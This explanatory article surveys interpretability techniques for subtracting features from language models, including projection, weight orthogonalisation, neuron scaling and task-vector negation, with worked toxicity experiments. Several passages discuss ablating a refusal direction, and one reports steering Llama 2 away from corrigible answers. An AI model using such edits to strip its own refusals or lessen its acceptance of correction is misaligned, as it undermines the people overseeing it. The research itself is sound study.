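# Can Failures of Omission in Language Models Be Fixed by Subtracting Something?

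## What does it mean to subtract something from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, it picks a token, appends it and runs again. Training sets the network's weights, usually billions of numbers, which then stay the same from run to run. On each run, the model computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text at each layer.

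Some failures of language models are failures of commission, in which the model does something it should not, such as insulting a user or inventing a court case. Others are failures of omission, in which it refuses a harmless request, leaves a question unanswered or does not finish a calculation. Developers mostly repair both by adding something, usually more training. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tried removing a direction in the activations, a group of neurons or a component of the weights. Removal can only work if something present in the model causes the failure. It might help if the model has stored a fact and some active part of the network blocks the answer, but it cannot produce a fact the model never learned.

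### The running vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned list of numbers for that token. Every layer adds two further vectors to it:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model rescales h and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole computation in essentially these two steps.

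Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. They also saw hints that some components do this, so a transformer may already subtract things from itself before any researcher intervenes. The output weights of certain neurons point almost opposite to their input weights, so each of these neurons cancels whatever activates it.

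Attention moves information between positions. For the current token, each attention head assigns a weight to each token up to and including that one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current token's stream. Without attention, the model could predict the next token only from the current one.

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies h by an input matrix, which gives a longer list of numbers, typically four times the length of the stream according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and then applies a non-linear function to each number. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word neuron for the values that come out of that function. Each neuron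 has its own output vector w, and the layer adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation n:

feed-forward output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Setting a neuron to zero deletes one term of this sum. The feed-forward layers that compute these sums hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues noted in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They found that a neuron's input weights tend to match some pattern in the text, and that its output vector, especially in the upper layers, favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

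### Why researchers look for directions

Switching off one neuron usually won't subtract just one concept from a language model, because most neurons respond to more than one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works reasonably well as long as only a few features are active at once.

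A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activations, and so is a combination of entries in the residual stream. If h is a vector of activations and v is a vector of length one pointing along a feature's direction, the dot product h·v measures how much of the feature is in h. The idea that features are directions goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman". How often such analogies held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

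The hypothesis in the survey's title has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. A circle needs two dimensions, so deleting one direction would leave part of the information behind. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because one can always reply that the feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, a linear readout of the activations told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "mine" from "yours" with 99%. The model did represent the stones linearly, but by whose they were rather than by color. According to the survey, relations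 that appear often in training data, such as country and capital, tend to become linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not.

None of this shows that the model uses a direction to produce its output. A feature can be readable from the activations without affecting the output, so an intervention is needed to test whether it does.

### How to find one

The commonest recipe is a difference of averages. One collects texts that show a trait and texts that do not, runs both through the model, and records the activations at one layer:

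v = (average h over texts with the trait) − (average h over texts without it)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the two sides as similar as they could. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter over the dataset, which cancelled whatever the two prompts shared. Smaller samples can also work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a set-up with 50 synthetic texts on each side. It also describes the main alternative, training a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart and using its weights as v.

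Averaging cancels only what the two sides have in common. If the hostile texts in a sample also happen to be shorter and use more slang, v will partly encode those differences, and subtracting v will also remove some slang. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this contamination to superposition combined with finite data.

A sparse autoencoder starts without a named trait. It is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

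h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the activation of one latent, which is never negative and nearly always zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f values. Bricken and colleagues fitted such networks, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, to 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A person or another model then labels a latent by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

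Relying on the labels of latents is risky when removing a concept. The concept may be split over several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes this point. It also reports a benchmark on controlling a model's output language, in which plain difference-of-means directions scored 84.5 and the same method applied to autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two pipelines used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the autoencoder alone. Still, autoencoders are useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which feature to look for.

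### Five operations

**Steering by a negative multiple.** While the model runs, one replaces h by

h′ = h − αv

with α a fixed positive number. Panickssery and colleagues applied their vectors at every token after the user's prompt. Larger multiples shifted behaviour at a price, because the quality of the text fell, and they limited the range for that reason. Turning down an autoencoder latent is the same operation with d in place of v. It matters there to subtract only the latent's own contribution from h. Swapping h for the autoencoder's reconstruction would also throw away everything the autoencoder failed to capture, and the experiment would then measure two changes at once.

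**Projection.** With v of length one,

h′ = h − (h·v)v

This removes exactly as much of v as h contains, so it needs no strength setting. It is what most researchers mean by ablating a direction. If it is applied at only one layer, later layers can add v back.

**Orthogonalising the weights.** One can apply the same formula to the model's weights instead of its activations. Each vector w that a component can add to the stream becomes

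w′ = w − (w·v)v

or, for a whole matrix W with these vectors as rows and v as a row vector, W′ = W − Wvᵀv. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this to every matrix that contributes to the residual stream, with a direction that is active on names the model does not recognise. Since the stream is a sum and no term of the sum now has any component along v, the direction stays empty at every layer. The edit is permanent and costs nothing when the model runs.

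**Scaling neurons.** A neuron's activation n becomes

n′ = αn, with α between 0 and 1

and α = 0 is ablation. Removing less can work better than removing everything. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, ranked neurons by how well each one tells toxic sentences from harmless ones. In their tests on one model, zeroing more than about 2,000 of the top neurons damaged its language and even began to raise toxicity, whereas halving them stayed useful up to about 4,000. They conjecture that a damped neuron still passes on the contextual signals that the rest of the network relies on. Their final method sets the factor neuron by neuron:

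α = 1 − 2(A − 0.5)

where A is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. A neuron at 0.5 is guessing and keeps its full strength, one at 0.75 drops to half, and a perfect detector goes silent. Strictly, they scale the value just before the non-linear function, which lets them build the change into the weights by multiplying one row of the input matrix, and its bias term, by α.

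**Negating a task vector.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on some task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the change this makes to the weights, τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original). To remove an ability they computed

θ′ = θ(original) − λτ

and chose λ on held-out data. So one first trains the unwanted behaviour in, in order to learn which way to move, and then goes the other way from the starting point. They tried this on an image-recognition model with eight tasks ranging from satellite images to traffic signs. Average accuracy on the tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a separate control task slipped only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size took the eight tasks down to just 60.9%, so the direction of the change did most of the work.

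### Removing too much

A two-dimensional example shows how the first two operations differ. If h = (2, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the component of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4.

| Edit | Vector afterwards | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| subtract half the component, 2.2v | (0.68, 2.24) | 2.2 |
| project v out, subtracting 4.4v | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0 |
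| subtract a fixed 6v | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 |

Projection brings the component along v to zero whatever h was. The fixed subtraction takes 6 from a component of 4.4, which leaves −1.6. If v runs from polite to hostile, this pushes the activation past neutral towards whatever lies opposite hostility, perhaps gushing politeness, perhaps something that never occurred in training. At a position where the component was only 1, the result is −5. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which treats steering as a control engineering problem, similarly defines overshoot as the point where the remaining error turns against its original direction.

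The length of v therefore matters when one subtracts a fixed multiple of it, but not when one projects it out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a well-known analysis of refusal by Arditi and colleagues used one computed vector in both ways and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both interventions worked, but they test slightly different claims, because subtracting a fixed multiple depends on a distance along v, while projection depends only on the line v lies on.

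Projection can also remove the wrong amount, because zero may not be the neutral value. If ordinary text without the trait has an average component of 3 along v, projecting to zero removes the excess and another 3. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that projection is not guaranteed to leave a meaningful activation, and reports that one model's output became nonsense. In a test in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), projection at a single layer erased both the target category and the categories it should have preserved.

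### Why the minus sign settles nothing

Subtracting v is the same as adding −v, and which of the two vectors is called v depends on which set of texts the researcher listed first. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for corrigibility, a model's readiness to accept changes to itself. On held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. If they had swapped the two sets of texts, the same change to the model that lowered the probability to 0.45 would have been described as adding a vector for resistance to change.

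An edit should be called subtractive along a direction if it only takes away what the model had put there, moving the component towards its neutral value and no further. By that standard, the fixed subtraction in the table was two edits, because it removed 4.4v and then added 1.6 units in the opposite direction. Negating a task vector counts as removal only if the original model had the ability. The image model did, since it scored 64.8% before the edit.

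Deleting part of a network can also strengthen a trait. If a neuron has been adding −2v to the residual stream, setting its output to zero raises the component along v by 2. The model then does more of something because a suppressor has been removed. Removing a suppressor could fix a failure of omission in the same way.

Additive repairs supply what the model did not compute or did not have:

- Positive steering adds a feature to the activations, as when researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.
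- Fact editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular subject.
- Retrieval puts a relevant document into the prompt and leaves the weights alone.
- Training adjusts the weights on new examples, and Ilharco and colleagues found that adding task vectors can carry the result over to another copy of the model.
- More computation lets the model work through intermediate steps, or make several attempts, before it commits to an answer.

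## How can one tell whether a failure has a present or a missing cause?

The text of an answer shows whether a failure is one of commission or of omission, but not what caused it inside the network. There may be an active component whose removal would stop the failure (a present cause), or the model may lack knowledge, a signal or a computation that the right behaviour needs (a missing cause). Either can lie behind either kind of failure:

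| | Present cause | Missing cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission** | The model insults a user because a feature for hostility is active. | The model invents a biography because no signal tells it that the name is unfamiliar. |
| **Omission** | The model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the word "kill" sets off a refusal. | The model cannot name the winner of a match that took place after its training ended. |

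These diagnoses are likely, but any of them could be wrong in a given model. Two of the examples also invite the wrong repair. A model that invents a biography lacks a signal to stop, but the invention looks like surplus text to cut. The model that refused to explain the command was already able to explain it, but developers might mistake the refusal for a lack of helpfulness and try to train the model to be more helpful.

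### Ten candidate answers

Suppose a model chooses among ten answers to a question. The correct answer has score 2, one wrong competitor has 3, and the other eight have 0. Softmax gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so the correct one gets

e² / (e² + e³ + 8) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09 + 8) = 0.21

The competitor gets 0.57, and the model answers wrongly. Now a researcher finds the component that gives the competitor its 3 points and ablates it. The competitor's score drops to 0, and the correct answer wins with

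7.39 / (7.39 + 9) = 0.45

If the model never learned the fact, the correct answer also has a score of 0. Its probability starts at 0.03, and the same ablation raises it to 0.10, the probability of guessing correctly at random among ten answers.

The ablation roughly tripled the probability of the correct answer in the model that had not learned it, but only about doubled it in the model that had, so a proportional gain is a poor sign that the knowledge was there. A better sign is the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of each of the eight bystanders, which the ablation does not change. This ratio is about 7.4 to 1 if the model had learned the answer and 1 to 1 if it had not. Removing a competitor can only uncover a preference for the right answer that already exists. Raising the correct answer's score to 4 would create that preference and give the answer a probability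 of 0.66 with the competitor still in place, but whoever sets the score has to know the answer already.

Real components rarely affect the score of only one answer, and removing one changes what later layers compute. The arithmetic may still explain why rank reduction, which removes the minor components of a weight matrix, can lead a model to give a correct answer.

### When an absence counts as a cause

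Saying that a lack of knowledge caused a failure raises an old problem in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates it with a case from McGrath. Abigail goes on holiday, and her neighbour Byron promises to water her plant. He doesn't, nor does another neighbour, Chris, and the plant dies. Most people would say that Byron's omission killed the plant, but not that Chris's did, yet the only relevant difference is Byron's promise. If such expectations made no difference, everyone who failed to water the plant would be among the causes of its death. Some philosophers, including Armstrong, avoid this by denying that absences cause anything.

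Missing knowledge in a language model, too, is a fault only if we would expect the model to have it. Nobody faults a model for not knowing what a particular stranger ate this morning, but not knowing the capital of France would be a fault, because the training text states it many times.

The cause of an absence is easier to identify when there is an inhibitor. In the neuron diagrams that philosophers of causation use, one neuron can keep another silent by firing. That silence has a positive event as its cause, which one can find without asking what anybody promised. Switching off the inhibitor then lets the second neuron fire, as long as something else is driving it. Philosophers call this double prevention, because one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. The encyclopedia's example is a catapult held back by a catch until someone releases it. Aronson held that releasing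 such a catch only enables the motion and does not cause it. *Absence and Abnormality* (2022), by contrast, uses double-prevention mechanisms as counterexamples to the view that norms determine which absences are causes. A repairer does not have to settle that dispute, since on either view the catapult must already be under tension. Releasing the catch of a slack catapult launches nothing, and the ablation similarly did nothing useful for the model that had never learned the answer.

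### The Sprague effect

Brains contain real inhibitors, and a well-known experiment on cats removed the effect of one. *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966) describes how James Sprague first removed the entire occipito-temporal cortex, which includes the visual areas, on one side of the brain. This left each cat blind in the opposite half of its visual field. Neurologists had attributed such blindness to the missing cortex and thought it permanent. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, and vision returned to the blind half.

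The superior colliculi are paired midbrain centres that help turn the eyes and head towards things. Sprague concluded that the colliculus on the side of the first lesion was intact but suppressed by inhibition from the other side. Cutting the fibres that connect the two colliculi also restored vision. Cats with smaller cortical lesions recover much of their ability on their own, but Sprague recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that removing the colliculus on the same side as the lesion permanently abolished that recovery.

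The removal worked even though Sprague was wrong for more than twenty years about where the inhibition began. In 1989 and 1990, Sprague, Wallace and Rosenquist traced it to the substantia nigra, a structure deeper in the midbrain whose fibres run through the bridge. The recovery was also narrower than "vision" suggests. Sprague's memoir describes a recovery of orienting, meaning that the cats again turned towards things on that side. *Seeing without a Scene* (2024), a review, places the effect within a wider pattern in which each hemisphere inhibits the other, so damage to one side frees the healthy side to suppress what remains of the damaged one.

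The same blindness can also go away with nothing removed. In *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* (2019), Dakos, Walker and colleagues gave three blinded cats daily training in which a light and a sound came from the same spot in the blind half. After seven weeks, all three responded to lights there. When identical lights appeared on both sides at once, two of the cats preferred the side that had been blind. The inhibitory fibres were still in place, and the researchers presume that training restored a balance between excitation and inhibition.

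Fixing a language model's failure by adding something does not prove that the cause was missing, since in the lesion studies, training overcame a failure that a second lesion could also cure. A failure can also have both a present and a missing cause. The first lesion took away excitation and left the inhibition unopposed. Removing the inhibition was enough to restore orienting, although the cortex was still missing.

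### Testing a suspected cause

With a language model, the equivalent of the second lesion is to ablate the suspected component and see whether the failure stops. If it does, the component was necessary. Amplifying the component in cases where the model behaves well tests whether it is sufficient to produce the failure. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution" and steering "suggests sufficiency in a context". A component that is necessary for refusals on one set of prompts may have no effect on another.

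*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a fairly complete set of tests on a divergent mode of response that it calls derailing. Adding a direction fitted at layer 40 produced the behaviour. Projecting the same direction out at all 80 layers cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the items, and from 23 to 5 on the other half, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour, but not all. The directions fitted separately on each half had a cosine similarity of 0.82, close to the value of 1 for identical directions.

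They also projected out a random direction, which left 19 and 23 derailed responses. This control is needed because almost any disturbance changes a model's output somewhat. However, the activation vector usually has only a small component along a random direction, so projecting that direction out may remove next to nothing, which would make the comparison unfair. In this experiment the random ablation changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, which shows that it affected the output and that the behaviour persisted anyway.

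When researchers add a direction instead of removing one, they can compare it with a random direction of exactly the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes pushing a Qwen model from English towards Chinese. The fitted direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. The same control works for accuracy. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), only a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A random direction shifted it by 0.8 percentage points and an orthogonal one by 0.3.

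What a model does after an ablation is often more informative than what it stops doing. When the same Qwen researchers removed the language component while the model was writing Chinese, its output moved towards English. They interpreted this as a fallback to English, and did not claim that the model strictly needed the direction to have a language at all. The fallback also shows the cause of a needless refusal. If the model explains the command once the refusal component is gone, it had the explanation and something was blocking it. If it gives a confident wrong answer instead, it lacked the explanation and the refusal was hiding that.

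Zero need not be neutral for a neuron any more than for a projected direction, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other values that researchers give an ablated component:

- its average over a reference set of inputs,
- its value on a contrasting input,
- the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and defined

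λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the value a researcher gives the component, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. At λ = 1 nothing has changed. At 0 the component no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then on the true statement m is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the distinction. Setting it to zero, the standard ablation, gives λ = −2, which is well past the value for a false statement, so an ablation meant to delete the signal instead reverses it at double strength.

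### What can mislead

Sometimes an ablation changes little because other parts of the network compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this compensation in ablation studies of factual recall and named it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of different models and described it as imperfect and noisy. It is natural to picture a spare part that switches on when the main one fails.

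Ahmad and colleagues have evidence for another picture. In four models they found one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the model's true-or-false verdict. They then weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured how much each of 81 components downstream supported the correct verdict. For 68 of them, support changed nearly in a straight line:

support = own contribution + γλ

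γ was negative for 52 of the 68 components. These components were already working against the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the signal they opposed grew weaker. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers turned the signal down and then reversed it. A component that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat at first and then jumped. Because the researchers picked the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, we can infer little from this share about networks in general.

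An ablation therefore measures a net effect, which can be small even when the component has large effects that cancel out. In an example from the philosophical literature, birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too, so the pill makes no overall difference to the risk if the two effects are equal. Copies of the same information cause a similar problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that a model can re-derive at one token what a researcher removed at another, so its experiments steer features in both directions instead of ablating them. So a failure that survives an ablation may still have a present cause, spread over more components than the researcher removed.

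A direction can predict a failure without offering a way to correct it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A classifier reading the activations could tell these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common kind would have scored 66.7%. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with such directions on 1,273 questions, and accuracy hardly changed. The same method did have an effect when used to steer refusal. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas ten random erasures changed it by 0.3 points on average.

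The erasure result suggests that the model was using what Liu erased to get answers right. About 88% of the direction coincided with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so little of it was specific to this failure. The knowledge wasn't missing either, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on new questions by 7.4 points. The classifier was weak, so the failure to steer is less surprising than it seems from the numbers in the abstract, but other papers also report gaps between detecting something and controlling it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found in six main comparisons across three models that the direction that best detected a concept was never the one that best steered it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of turning a readable sign of correctness into an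 intervention. In small tests, all seven changed the output, but none in the intended way. Neurons that predict hallucination without controlling it are another example.

Steering that works may do so through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) by copying activations from one run of a model into another. In one task, a small Qwen model read a film review and chose between "great" and "terrible". Copying the whole final activation vector from a negative review into a run on a positive one moved the answer exactly as far as switching the reviews would. Copying only the vector's component along one learned direction moved it three times as far.

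A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up. If the direction contributes 3 and the whole vector contributes 1, the rest must contribute about −2. Ordinary training rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions whose effect the rest of the vector normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. At some places in the network, copying the whole vector had no significant effect but a learned direction did, mostly by changing where later layers attended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described a related illusion and traced it to a normally dormant pathway, though other researchers dispute that reading.

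The same could happen with refusal. A strong enough vector might make a model refuse everything even if its everyday refusals have a different cause, and subtracting the vector would then not remove them. Copying the whole activation vector from a successful run is a useful check because it involves no training that could inflate the result.

Finally, an intervention can appear to cure a failure by breaking the model. For example, a model that produces only gibberish no longer produces insults. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) guards against this mistake by plotting how often steering flipped a model's answer alongside how often no answer could be extracted from the output. The mistake is less likely with failures of omission if one counts fulfilled requests or correct answers, which gibberish does not increase. Counting refusals is not enough, because gibberish reduces those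 too.

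## Can toxicity be subtracted?

Experiments on toxicity report at least two numbers, because a broken model can also score as non-toxic. The first is a toxicity score from an automatic classifier, usually Detoxify or Google's Perspective API, which rates how abusive a text is. The second is usually perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. A good edit lowers the toxicity score and barely changes the perplexity.

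### Training the toxicity in, then going the other way

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues tried negating a task vector on GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards. They fine-tuned it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then took the change in weights from fine-tuning and subtracted a multiple of it from the original model. To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 texts from each version, all beginning with "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic continuations more likely.

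| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity rose by half a point because the researchers used the largest multiple that kept it within 0.5 of the original. The method reduced toxicity less in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, toxic outputs fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

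Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making the model worse at predicting toxic comments. It removed all the toxicity, but only by destroying the model. Toxic comments consist mostly of ordinary words and grammar, and a model's predictions of them can get worse without limit, so the model probably lost its ability to write English along with its ability to write abuse. Gradient ascent may have changed the model in the right direction but gone too far. With an image model, Ilharco and colleagues got a better trade-off by stopping partway between the original and its gradient-ascent version than by negating the task vector.

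Fine-tuning on clean comments, those with a score below 0.2, probably did worse because GPT-2 already wrote acceptable text about 95% of the time and clean examples contain little information about what to avoid. Training on them also shifts the model towards the style of online comments, which may explain the higher perplexity on Wikipedia. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had reported that further training on non-toxic text made models less toxic when they wrote unprompted, but that a suitable prompt could still make them produce toxic text.

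Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had changed the model a lot. If a model is already very toxic, training it on toxic comments changes it little, so the difference in weights is a poor guide to which way to move the weights.

### What a toxic task vector shares with others

Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model things unrelated to toxicity, such as how to write a short post, and subtracting the whole task vector removes those too. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) split the vector before subtracting. They compared the task vector of a toxic version of Llama 2 7B with those of seven other fine-tuned versions, trained on material such as physics texts and general instructions.

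The comparison works on one weight matrix at a time. If W is the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix, a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ gives a set of directions, the columns of U, along which W can alter the layer's output. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto those directions. Multiplying the projections of two task vectors, P₁P₂, leaves a direction they share unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and sends a direction that belongs to only one of them to zero. Real task vectors never line up perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues counted a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeded 0.85. The eigenvalue is the square of a cosine, so for two vectors this allows an angle of about 23 degrees. The rest is a subtraction:

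W(unique) = W − P(shared)W

They then negated only the unique part. In the table, the control score averages four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

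The two control scores in the last row belong to two edits, one for each toxic dataset. Most of the damage to general ability came from the shared part. On a set of hard reasoning problems, for example, subtracting the whole vector lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 30.1%, while subtracting the unique part left it at 36.3% or 37.8%. Control scores also depended on the pool of other models. They fell most when the comparison used only two task vectors, presumably because two vectors reveal little of what toxic training has in common with other training.

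### Toxic neurons or a toxic direction?

Developers usually reduce toxicity through preference training. One common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B. They trained a linear classifier to find a toxicity direction, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with it. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

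DPO hardly changed the weights and left the toxic output vectors intact, but the toxic neurons' activations fell. In GPT-2, this happened because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream out of the region where those neurons respond. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect on toxicity by multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its pre-DPO value of 0.453. In Llama 2, similar interventions restored at most about half of the lost toxicity.

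This experiment shows that a few neurons are enough to bring toxicity back, but not that quieting them was what had reduced it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that in four models by setting each original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changing nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the analysis, used a different measure and put the share at 31.8%.

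The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons all over the network. A neuron can lower the toxic component of the stream in four ways:

- If its output vector points towards toxicity and its activation is positive, the activation can fall.
- If the vector points towards toxicity and the activation is already negative, it can become more negative.
- If the vector points away from toxicity and the activation is positive, it can rise.
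- If the vector points away from toxicity and the activation is negative, it can move up towards zero.

In Llama 3.1, each group made up about a quarter of the neurons that reduced toxicity. Copying the activations of all four groups into the original models reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models and slightly less in the other two. Copying could outperform DPO because DPO also pushes a little under half of all neurons towards toxicity, and Yang and colleagues didn't copy the activations of those neurons.

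Ablating individual neurons also does little to reduce toxicity. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) silenced the 500 most toxic neurons, and the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The outputs of the remaining neurons can still add up to the same direction. Yet when Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of a single toxic neuron's output vector from GPT-2's last layer, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305. The two scores come from different classifiers, but the interventions also differ. Silencing a neuron removes only what that neuron wrote to the stream, whereas subtracting its vector counteracts toxicity that any neuron wrote.

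Duan and colleagues therefore removed directions instead of neurons. They compared toxic with non-toxic sentences at each layer and kept the directions that favoured words on a list of swear words. They then merged these directions into one small subspace and projected it out of the feed-forward weights.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxic subspace removed | Random subspace removed | Perplexity before and after |
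|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 10.60, 11.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 9.71, 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 15.76, 17.37 |

The random control rules out general damage as the explanation for the drop in toxicity. So toxicity does have a cause present in the model, but that cause is a small set of directions to which thousands of neurons contribute. Removing those directions reduced toxicity by only about half.

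### Making toxicity easier to remove

How cleanly one can remove a direction depends on what else lies near it. Let v be the toxicity direction and u the direction of some harmless feature, both of length one. After steering, h′ = h − αv, and the harmless feature's component is

h′·u = h·u − α(v·u)

If v and u are perpendicular, v·u is zero and subtracting toxicity doesn't change the harmless feature. If v·u is 0.8, subtracting 5 units of toxicity also removes 4 units of the harmless feature.

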